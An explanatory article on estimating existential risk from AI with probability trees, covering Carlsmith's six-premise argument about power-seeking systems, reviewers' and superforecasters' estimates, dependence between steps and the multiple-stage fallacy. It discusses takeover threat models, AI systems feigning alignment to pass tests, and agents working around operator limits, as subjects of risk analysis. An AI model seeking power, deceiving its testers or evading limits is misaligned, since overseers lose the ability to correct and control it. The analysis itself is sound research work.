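# Modelling the outcomes of transformative AI with decision trees, causal models and scenarios

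## What a tree of AI outcomes is: Carlsmith's six-step estimate

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Researchers have no record of past cases from which to estimate its outcomes, as an insurer estimates fire risk from past house fires. Many therefore break the future into steps, such as whether the technology will arrive, whether developers will be able to control it and whether a failure would spread. They assign a probability to each step and combine these into a single figure for the chance of disaster. A probability tree is a diagram of such steps as successive uncertain events, in which each path from root to tip is one possible course of events.

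Most of these estimates concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Authors define it differently. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, loosely follows Ord and counts any event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilization could realistically take, so people can survive an existential catastrophe in his sense. "P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such an outcome. Two people who quote a P(doom) may mean different events and dates.

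### The parts of a tree

A chance point represents a question whose answer nobody in the model controls. The branches leaving it are the possible answers. Exactly one of them must be true, so their probabilities add up to 1. At a choice point, somebody picks which branch to follow, and the branches have no probabilities. Each path stops at an end state, which the modeller can give a value in money, lives or any other unit. A tree with choice points and values is called a decision tree.

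The probability on a branch is a conditional probability. P(B|A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. To find the probability of a whole path, one multiplies along it by the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The rule is a theorem and holds for any events. People often use the simpler product P(A) × P(B) × P(C) instead, which is correct only when the events are independent, meaning that learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the others. If several paths lead to the same outcome, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those paths.

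Suppose a company has finished an AI system and can either release it now or test it for another year. The system has a serious flaw with probability 0.2 if the company releases it now, and 0.1 if it tests first and repairs what it finds. A flawed system causes an accident with probability 0.5. Users make mistakes, so even a sound system causes an accident with probability 0.05. The company values a release without an accident at 100 now or 90 after a year's delay, and an accident at −400 in either case.

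| Path | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw, accident | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Flaw, no accident | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| No flaw, accident | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| No flaw, no accident | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |

The probabilities of the two accident paths add up to 0.14 for immediate release and 0.095 after testing. The expected value of an action is the sum of each end state's value times its probability. Releasing now gives 0.86 × 100 + 0.14 × (−400) = 30. Testing first gives 0.905 × 90 + 0.095 × (−400) = 43.45, so the company should test. That advice depends on the values as much as on the probabilities. If an accident had a value of only −100, releasing now would have the slightly higher expected value, 72 against 71.95.

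The same table shows how large an error can result from wrongly assuming independence. Under immediate release, the overall probability of a flaw is 0.2 and that of an accident is 0.14. Multiplying them gives 0.028, but the true probability of both a flaw and an accident is 0.10, more than three times as high.

Trees of AI outcomes go back at least to 2012. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, included a tree with a single chance point, which branched on which transformative event comes first. Luke Muehlhauser gave a probability of 0.01 to "friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity, 0.52 to unfriendly AI, 0.07 to whole-brain emulation (a working computer copy of a human brain), 0.35 to some other doom, and 0.05 to anything else. He offered these numbers, which must add up to 1, purely as an illustration.

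He then sketched ways to extend the tree. One version was meant to show how the odds would change if a safety-minded private group put $30 billion or more into brain emulation within thirty years. A reader pointed out that the branches that assumed this push and the branches that assumed no push should each have added up to 1. The mistake was to confuse the probability of an outcome given the push with the probability of both the push and the outcome. Another reader worried that "unfriendly AI" covers so many different designs and histories that nobody could honestly assign a probability to the whole category. Muehlhauser remarked that such trees become enormous very quickly as variables are added.

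### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report in April 2021 as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He covers only catastrophes in which AI systems take power that nobody meant to give them, and he argues for most of his numbers. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those in which an AI's faulty goals cause the damage without the AI trying to gain power.

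Carlsmith's estimate concerns what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world that represents with reasonable accuracy what gaining and keeping power would do for them. Carlsmith hypothesises that such a system will by default have reason to seek power, whatever its final objective, because power helps with most objectives. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS for power-seeking) if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any input it will actually meet once deployed. This is a weaker requirement than good behaviour on every conceivable input.

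Each premise below concerns the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. The names are the ones Carlsmith and his reviewers use. The last two columns come from multiplying his numbers.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | This premise and all before it | Path stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 65% | 65% | 35% |
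| Incentives: "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems" | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Alignment difficulty: practically PS-aligned APS systems will be "much harder to develop" than misaligned ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they "seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways", such as together causing over $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
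| Disempowerment: this power-seeking will grow, taken together, "to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe: "This will constitute an existential catastrophe" | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith defends every major input in his report except the 65% for Timelines. That figure comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute their own estimates.

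In Carlsmith's sense of the word, there are "incentives" to build flammable tables if people will buy tables and manufacturers can build only flammable ones, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. He gives 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very useful for many tasks, and because they may appear as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. The other 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do the work instead.

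Carlsmith gives the alignment-difficulty premise 40% but is openly unsure about it. He expects full alignment to be very hard under present methods, in which developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. Practical alignment could be much easier because it depends on a system's capabilities and circumstances as well as its objectives, and developers have some control over all three. The premise also compares the difficulty of building aligned systems with that of building misaligned ones that someone would still want to deploy, and testing, liability and fear of public anger all make an obviously dangerous system less attractive. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but Carlsmith regards this as a fairly specific behaviour that requires, among other things, that the system care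 about being deployed and that nobody catch it.

If alignment is hard and the incentives are strong, Carlsmith gives a 65% chance of serious failures, meaning ones that do at least a trillion dollars of damage. He expects many developers to have access to the technology, some of them careless, and competition to push the others to keep up. He leaves a 35% chance that such failures don't happen, because he expects smaller ones first ("warning shots") and because everyone concerned has strong reasons to avoid so much damage. He estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, so a trillion dollars is roughly six times that.

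Damage equal to six Hurricane Katrinas would still fall far short of ending human control, and Carlsmith gives the Disempowerment premise only 40%. To gain more power, an AI system needs computing capacity, money, and people or machines to act for it. Its hacking has to beat the defences of the time, which other AI systems may help run. Societies also learn from accidents. Carlsmith points to the retreat from nuclear power after well-publicised accidents and to the general avoidance of human cloning. But he says correction could fail if AI abilities rise too fast for people to learn, or if safe systems cost so much more than risky ones that cautious developers fall behind. He gives the last premise 95% but admits that he has not thought about it very much.

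The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Drawn as a tree, the argument is a single path with one exit at each step. The two largest exits, Timelines and Alignment difficulty, together account for two thirds of the probability. Another 8% exits at Disempowerment, where AI systems seeking power have done over a trillion dollars of damage but humans have kept or regained control. This outcome counts as "no existential catastrophe". Carlsmith sets aside the question of what anyone should do about the risk, so the tree has no choice points or values. It therefore cannot by itself rank policies.

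Carlsmith lists several doubts about the method. People may fail to imagine the earlier premises as true when they judge a later one. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each added premise lowers the result. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false, for instance if somebody deploys a dangerous system that was not even superficially attractive. For this last reason he treats the figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add perhaps a percentage point or two. When he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He reports that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about.

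In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to above 10%, without giving new numbers for the separate premises. Modest increases in five of them would be enough to double the original total. It reaches 10.4% if Timelines and High-impact failures rise from 65% to 75%, Incentives from 80% to 92%, and Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment from 40% to 46%.

### What other people put into the same tree

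Open Philanthropy asked other researchers and philosophers to review the report and give their own probabilities for the premises, and published the answers of twelve of them. Later it paid for a second round by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. It says the contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment was worth $231,000. The superforecasters first answered alone, in September 2022. They then debated on a shared platform, where others joined them, and gave final forecasts in May 2023.

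| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Range among the reviewers | Superforecasters alone, median | Superforecasters, May 2023, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 13.5% | 5% |
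| Catastrophe | 95% | under 0.1% to 98% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 0.3% | 1% |

The ranges for the separate premises leave out Nate Soares, who used a shorter version of the argument. The reviewer who gave the lowest answer on Catastrophe may have misread the question.

Reviewers can reach the same overall probability while disagreeing widely about the premises. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both ended at about 2%. Wallace thought APS systems unlikely by 2070 (10%) but failures almost certain if the earlier premises held (95%). The engineer thought such systems very likely (90%) but big failures unlikely (10%), because warning shots and correction would prevent them. A discovery about the pace of AI progress would therefore change Wallace's estimate a great deal and the engineer's hardly at all. Probably the best argument for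 drawing the tree is that it shows these differences, which can't be seen in the totals.

David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is so low mainly because he gave 0.1% on Alignment difficulty and 0.5% on Disempowerment. He wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. At the high end, Daniel Kokotajlo gave an overall 65%, although his six answers multiply to only about 44%. Reviewers could give a total that did not follow from their answers, and Kokotajlo was among those who suspected the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of splitting an event into many required stages and multiplying their probabilities to get a result that is too low.

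*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* rebuilds Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating models with uncertain inputs. It gives a figure of 9.15%, which later writers may see described as the reviewers' median. However, the median of the twelve reviewers' own totals is just under 3%, and their average is about 17%. The 9.15% is close to the product of the median answers to each premise, which is about 9% or 10% depending on how one treats missing answers. It combines different reviewers' answers, such as one person's timelines and another's view of warning shots, so it doesn't represent any actual reviewer's view. The model can also fit a distribution to the spread of opinion.

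A few reviewers were reluctant to accept the decomposition, and the Analytica model shows blanks for them. Wallace gave no number for Catastrophe, and an anonymous computer scientist gave none for Alignment difficulty. Soares, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI, used the shorter version in Carlsmith's appendix. It has three premises: APS systems become feasible, aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned but tempting ones, and deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's numbers for these are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He called this a bit too low, partly because the three premises leave out other routes to catastrophe. Most of the chance he gave to survival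 came from the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives later than he expects. He also thought that Carlsmith had the argument backwards, and that survival is the outcome that needs many conditions.

The gap between 5% and 77% reflects a disagreement about technology. Soares thinks that the ability to overpower everyone else at once depends mainly on high-quality thinking and arrives abruptly. For example, he says that knowing nine tenths of how to build a working nanomachine does not give you nine tenths of its effect. If so, an AI system passes quickly from too weak to do great harm to too strong to stop, and few failures are of a size that society could learn from. Carlsmith replied that aeroplanes and word processors also have a threshold below which they do not work, yet they improved gradually from poor beginnings. He found Soares's point more convincing for thinking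 itself, where a larger model might reason in ways that any number of smaller ones cannot. The multiplication shows where this disagreement affects the estimate, though not who is right, since a person persuaded by Soares has to raise the probabilities of both High-impact failures and Disempowerment.

The superforecasters differ most from Carlsmith on the last three premises. Their May 2023 medians imply a 42% probability that the first three are all true, twice his 21%, but only a 0.5% probability that the rest hold given those three, against his 25%. They thought it more likely than he did that powerful systems, strong incentives to build them and hard alignment problems would all arise, but they also expected people to cope. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, points out that the medians multiply to only about 0.2%, a fifth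 of the 1% that the group gave when asked for the total directly. The same forecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that humans losing control of it causes extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's future by 2200. The later date and the broader range of routes to catastrophe explain some of the difference, but it is hard to tell how much because the questions also define the technology differently.

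Carlsmith moved only a little towards these lower figures. The written reviews had not persuaded him, the forecasters' record is better evidence of their skill on shorter-term questions than on ones like these, and he already knew that many thoughtful people saw less risk than he did. He also regards the Catastrophe premise as largely a question of ethics, where a good forecasting record counts for less. That seems fair, but replacing the group's 40% with his 95% would raise their product only to about 0.5%, though that is more than double. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from High-impact failures and Disempowerment, which are predictions about what AI systems and societies will do. The superforecasters' scepticism about those two premises deserves more weight than he seems inclined to give it, though nobody has a track record on events of this kind.

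### The 2021 numbers in 2026

Carlsmith's estimate records what one careful person believed in 2021 and is not a current forecast. He abandoned the 5% figure within about a year. In November 2025, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In the original report, he had warned that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for worrying about AI.

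Events of 2025 and 2026 bear most directly on Timelines and Incentives. AI companies now compete openly to build systems that plan and act on their own for long stretches. Someone who treats both premises as settled and leaves the other four unchanged gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. But an APS system has to meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, and such systems may not be the most cost-effective choice when they first become possible, since a cheaper design without strategic awareness might do the same work. The other four probabilities should also change. For example, Carlsmith gave Alignment difficulty 40% in the belief that there might be fifty years for research, and if the technology comes early, less of that research will have been done.

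Incidents in which AI agents work around the limits their operators set bear on Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures. They are evidence that the problem is real, but they are also the warning shots that optimists rely on. Their effect on Disempowerment depends on how companies and governments respond.

Philosophers have meanwhile re-examined the reasoning under the later premises. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes objections by Gallow and Thorstad to the claim that AI agents will tend to want power. It notes that both mainly find that the claim lacks support and do not try to show that it is false. Such objections should lower a high probability, but they give little reason for one as low as 0.1%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses the meaning of "power" and cites Adam Bales, who distinguishes three senses of disempowerment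 and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's wording partly answers this objection, because his premise concerns the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. Still, he had barely examined his 95% estimate, which compares with a superforecasters' median of 40%, and it has less argument behind it than any other number in the tree.

Multiplying the probabilities gives a correct estimate only if five conditions hold, and the calculation itself can't show whether they do. Whoever supplies the numbers must have judged each premise as if the earlier ones were true. The tree must include every significantly likely route to the outcome, and Carlsmith concedes that his leaves some out. It must have separate end states for futures that differ in important ways, such as a trillion-dollar failure and an uneventful century. Each probability must be known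 well enough to be given as a single number. Finally, events must happen in the order drawn, without a later step, such as a ban by a frightened government, affecting an earlier step.

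## Dependence between the branches

Critics of trees like Carlsmith's often object to "multiplying probabilities", a phrase that conflates the chain rule, the assumption that the steps are independent, and the tendency to condition too little. The chain rule is exact as long as each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Independence is a substantive claim about the world, which a tree doesn't require and Carlsmith doesn't make. People condition too little when they estimate a conditional probability without really picturing a world in which the earlier steps came true. Their number then stays close to their unconditional estimate, which makes the product wrong even though they used the right formula.

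### What independence leaves out

Let X equal 1 if event A happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y do the same for event B. The expected value of X is then P(A), and that of Y is P(B). The product XY equals 1 only if both events happen, so its expected value is P(A and B). The covariance of the two events measures how far they tend to go together. It is the expected value of the product of their departures from their averages:

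Cov(A,B) = E[(X − P(A)) × (Y − P(B))]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[XY] − P(A)P(B), because the other terms cancel. Therefore:

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + Cov(A,B)

The covariance is exactly the error that a person makes by assuming independence. It is positive if the events tend to occur together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. For "A or B", one adds the two probabilities and subtracts P(A and B), which would otherwise count twice. This gives:

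P(A or B) = [1 − (1 − P(A))(1 − P(B))] − Cov(A,B)

The expression in square brackets is the value under independence. A positive covariance therefore raises the probability that both events happen and lowers, by the same amount, the probability that at least one does.

The error from assuming independence can become very large with more steps. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy. Each of five steps towards a disaster has probability 0.9 in a fragile world and 0.1 in a sturdy one. The steps are independent within either world, but nobody knows which world is real. Each step then has an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so someone who assumes independence calculates the probability of all five as 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The correct probability is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.1⁵, which is 29.5%.

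The chain rule gives the same 29.5% if each number on the path is properly conditional:

| Steps that have already happened | Probability that the world is fragile | Probability of the next step | Probability of the path up to and including that step | The same under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 41% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.890 | 36.5% | 12.5% |
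| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.899 | 32.8% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.900 | 29.5% | 3.1% |

Each step in this example is evidence about which world is real, though no step causes another. After two steps, it is nearly certain which world that is. This kind of dependence is easy to miss if a modeller checks only whether each step causes the next.

If any one of the five steps is enough for disaster, assuming independence gives a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The true figure is 70.5%, because in a sturdy world there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the steps happens. The expected number of steps that happen is 2.5 whether or not they are independent, but with two kinds of world, either all five happen or none does in 59% of cases, compared with 6% under independence.

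The direction of the error from assuming independence depends on the form of the model. If disaster requires every step and the steps are positively correlated, the assumption makes disaster look too unlikely. If any one of those steps is enough, it makes disaster look too likely. Carlsmith's tree has the first form. Soares thinks that survival requires many conditions, in which case treating them as independent makes survival look too unlikely. Negative dependence reverses these errors. A critic who says that an estimate is too low because it multiplies probabilities therefore has to specify which outcome requires all the steps and whether the dependence is positive or negative.

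### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades in machines with backups. A power station may have two emergency generators in case one fails, but a flood could stop both. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a help page from a maker of reliability software, defines common-cause failures as single faults that make several components fail. Its examples include vibration, temperature, contaminants and poor maintenance.

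The method divides each component's failure probability q into two shares. A share β comes from causes that disable all the components together, and the remaining 1 − β comes from faults peculiar to one component. For n identical components:

P(all n fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

Suppose each generator fails to start 1% of the time and β is 0.1. If the failures were independent, the probability of both failing would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The formula gives 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1 in 925, which is nearly eleven times as high. Adding a third generator would make total failure a hundred times less likely if failures were independent, but here it only lowers the probability to about 1 in 1,000, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, which another identical generator would not remove.

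A nuclear engineer can estimate β from past failures. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database of common-cause failures in American commercial reactors, which analysts use to set the parameters in their risk models. Nobody has a comparable record for the steps to an AI catastrophe. A modeller can still ask, as the engineer does, what might defeat several safeguards together, such as AI systems that hide their aims well, or competition so fierce that every company skips the same precautions. She can then estimate each step separately with and without that cause and average the results, as in the example of the two worlds. Bayesian networks show such shared causes as separate nodes in the diagram.

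### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the best-known critic of estimates that multiply probabilities along a long chain of steps. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers for the other two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

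Yudkowsky thinks Silver multiplied the wrong probabilities. Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won the early contests. As in the two-worlds example, a candidate who unexpectedly passes the first four stages is probably stronger than the experts thought, or the party leaders who oppose him are weaker, and either would also improve his chances in the last two.

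The comparison with the betting markets is slightly unfair to Silver. Traders in March knew how large Trump's victories had been and who was left in the race, whereas Silver's 50% had to cover every way Trump might have got through four stages, however narrowly. Still, the extra detail probably doesn't account for all of the difference between 25% and 74%.

People can know the rule and still break it. Yudkowsky adds that people who deliberately imagine a surprising success change their minds less than they would if they saw it happen. Partial correction helps less than one might expect. In the two-worlds example, a forecaster who knows that she must condition, but moves only half as far from 0.5 as she should at each step, would give probabilities of 0.5, 0.66, 0.695, 0.699 and 0.700. These multiply to 11%, which is better than the 3.1% she would get by using 0.5 at every step but well under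 half of the true 29.5%.

He also complains that people treat a stage as compulsory when it can be bypassed, though he thinks this did little harm in Silver's case. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version on an explanatory website, notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never had to pass the sixth stage as Silver described it. Leaving out a bypass lowers the estimate even if every conditional probability is correct, so this error is separate from mishandling dependence.

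Yudkowsky also says that people prefer middling probabilities. If an event with a true probability of 0.9 is split into ten required stages, the stages must average about 0.99 each. Someone who feels that it is arrogant to give any stage more than 0.9 will arrive at 35% or less for the whole event. He splits the markets' 74% into roughly 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention, and remarks that both numbers would have sounded overconfident without the markets to support them. He thinks that readers who have learned to fear overconfidence are especially prone to this error, and that a sceptic who wants a low estimate will be tempted to list more stages.

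The same preference for moderate probabilities inflates an estimate when any one stage is enough to produce the outcome. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* treats this error as the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. If an outcome has ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 1%, its total probability is just under 10%. Someone who is unwilling to go below 5% for any route will get about 40%.

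The chain rule is a theorem, so Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that nobody should reason in stages at all. Someone replying on LessWrong coined the name "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that the rule is false. They argued that the real mistakes are in how people use it: they treat optional stages as required, and they fail to imagine themselves in the world where the earlier stages have happened. A commenter under Yudkowsky's text quoted someone who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, a prediction tournament. This forecaster remembered the top performers breaking questions into stages all the time, and didn't recall anyone thinking the method inaccurate. Other commenters disliked the name "multiple stage fallacy", because calling the method a fallacy lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding an error in it.

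Yudkowsky called the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them with future technology, a ridiculous example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman had assigned probabilities to about thirty things that might go wrong. He replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and one reader thought his reply cleared him of the charge. Another found a more specific problem. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a patient would be successfully frozen and stay frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which should also raise the chance that somebody would develop the technology for revival. The difficulty of carrying such adjustments through thirty probabilities seems a better argument against very long chains than calling them a fallacy.

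Very few examples support the claim that estimates in stages usually come out too low. Yudkowsky chose Silver's forecast after it had begun to look wrong. The same method would have given low probabilities to most of the other candidates in that race, all of whom lost. A fair test would be to collect many such forecasts before the outcomes were known and score them afterwards.

### Experiments on judging conjunctions

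Psychologists have long reported what seems to be the opposite bias. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), participants chose between betting on a single event and betting on a series of such events. They overestimated the chance that every event in a series would occur and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

*Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), an early version of their 1974 *Science* paper, describes one such study. The simple bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, a probability of 0.50. The conjunctive bet was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, putting the marble back each time. A significant majority preferred this bet to the simple one, though its probability is only 0.9⁷, or 0.48. The disjunctive bet was on drawing red at least once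 in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles. People preferred the simple bet to this one, though the disjunctive bet has a probability of 0.52.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute these errors to anchoring, in which people start from the probability of one draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little. They expect anchoring to make people too hopeful about plans, which succeed only if every part goes right, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any essential part does. The same bias would lead someone judging AI risk by intuition to overestimate the probability of a catastrophe that requires six premises to be true, and to underestimate the probability of one that happens if any of six safeguards fails.

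People still overestimate joint probabilities after more experience with the single events. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, showed 29 students a sample of forty marbles from each of five boxes. The students then estimated the probability of drawing a given kind of marble from one box and a given kind from another. Most had taken a statistics course, and accurate answers raised their chance of a bonus. They overestimated the joint probabilities by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.03 for single draws. After a second round of samples, their estimates followed the true probabilities more closely, but the average overestimate was still 0.17. The overestimate was smaller in a second experiment, in which other participants had memory aids showing the probabilities of the single events.

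Most participants' answers fitted a weighted average better than a product. The version that Nilsson and colleagues tested gives the lower probability a weight of 0.8 and the higher one a weight of 0.2. For events with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, this rule gives 0.56, whereas the correct product is 0.40. A weighted average is always at least as high as the lower of the two probabilities, and the true probability of a conjunction is at most that high, so a person who judges this way will overestimate the conjunction except in the rare case where the two events always occur together.

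These experiments and the multiple-stage fallacy concern different tasks, so the sizes of the two biases cannot be compared directly. The participants had to combine probabilities in their heads, whereas a person who draws a tree leaves that to a calculator, which removes the error the experiments found. The draws were also independent by design, so nobody needed to revise a later probability after an earlier success. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) did vary whether the events had causal links, and its results suggest that people use different strategies to judge conjunctions. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's point may even help to explain why people fail to multiply. Outside the laboratory, one success often makes the next more likely, so a habit of not fully multiplying the probabilities would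 serve people fairly well.

Tversky and Kahneman's own paper offers support for Yudkowsky's complaints about conditioning and middling numbers. In one problem, two thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour and one third are another, and people judge from a sample which colour is in the majority. If four of the five balls drawn are red, the odds that red is the majority colour are 8 to 1. People typically give much less extreme odds, a pattern that psychologists call conservatism. The two-worlds example has the same structure, with five draws from one of two urns, so conservative forecasters will be too slow to conclude that they live in the fragile world.

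The preference for middling numbers appears in another of their experiments. One group named values that they thought had a 90% chance of being above, or below, the true figure for quantities such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. A second group saw the typical values and gave the odds for each. If neither group had been biased, the second would have answered 9 to 1, but its median answer was 3 to 1, or 75%. A check against the true figures confirmed that the second group was too cautious. Five steps at 75% multiply to 24%, while five at 90% multiply to 59%. The first group, however, was overconfident, so how people are asked for a number can determine which error they make.

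The superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises multiply to only a fifth of the overall probability they gave directly. They may have conditioned too little on the earlier premises, making the product too low, or they may have judged the whole by intuition, making the direct answer too high. Either error would produce a gap in this direction, so the gap alone isn't enough to tell which they made.

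### Correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers

The probabilities that reviewers put into Carlsmith's tree provide some weak evidence about dependence. An analysis on LessWrong compared the reviewers' answers for each of the fifteen possible pairs of the tree's six premises. In thirteen pairs, the correlation was positive, meaning that reviewers who gave a higher probability to one premise also tended to give a higher probability to the other. If each correlation were independently as likely to be negative as positive, thirteen or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time.

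The analyst told readers to put almost no trust in this test. The fifteen correlations come from the same dozen or so people and the same six columns of answers, so they are far from independent. The analyst also wondered whether the figure would have gone into the post if it had pointed the other way. Another problem is that Soares answered a version with only three premises, and the calculation split each of his last two answers, both 95%, into equal factors. This gave him about 97% or 98% on five of the six premises. In a group this small, one person with consistently extreme answers can produce positive correlations.

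Even a sound correlation between reviewers' estimates would not directly show that the events depend on each other, but it matters to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer is right. If she treats each reviewer's view as possibly correct, every premise that comes true leads her to put more trust in the reviewers who expected it, and they may also expect the next one. For instance, someone who thinks that abilities tend to arrive in sudden jumps will probably find both alignment difficulty and disempowerment more likely.

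For a reader torn between Carlsmith and Soares, ignoring dependence changes the estimate by a factor of about one and a half, far less than in the two-worlds example. On the three-premise version, Carlsmith's answers are 65%, 35% and 20%, and Soares's are 85%, 95% and 95%. A reader who trusts them equally might average their answers for each premise, giving 75%, 65% and 57.5%, and multiply the averages to get 28%. But if the first two premises come true, her trust in Soares should rise from 50% to 78%, which makes the last probability 79% rather than 57.5%. The correct total is the average of Carlsmith's total and Soares's, which is 41%. If she starts with only 10% trust in Soares, multiplying the weighted averages gives 7.6%, and the correct total is 11.8%.

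For some pairs of reviewers, multiplying the average probabilities overstates the risk instead. David Wallace gave 10% to the arrival of APS systems by 2070 and 95% to high-impact failures, while the anonymous software engineer gave 90% and 10%. If a reader trusts the two equally and ignores the two premises in between, the averages, 50% and 52.5%, multiply to 26%, nearly three times this reader's true figure of 9%. The product is too high because the arrival of such systems would be a reason to believe the engineer, who expects society to cope with them.

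### Bentham's Bulldog and the five barriers

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a chain of this kind to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* lists five things that could each prevent AI from killing or disempowering everyone. He gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he gives a 70% chance of "alignment by default", meaning that roughly the present training methods will be enough. If they aren't, he gives a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods will work. If those fail too, he gives a 60% chance that an alarming near-miss will lead governments to shut the technology down. Finally, he gives a 20% chance that even a hostile superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity. Disaster requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

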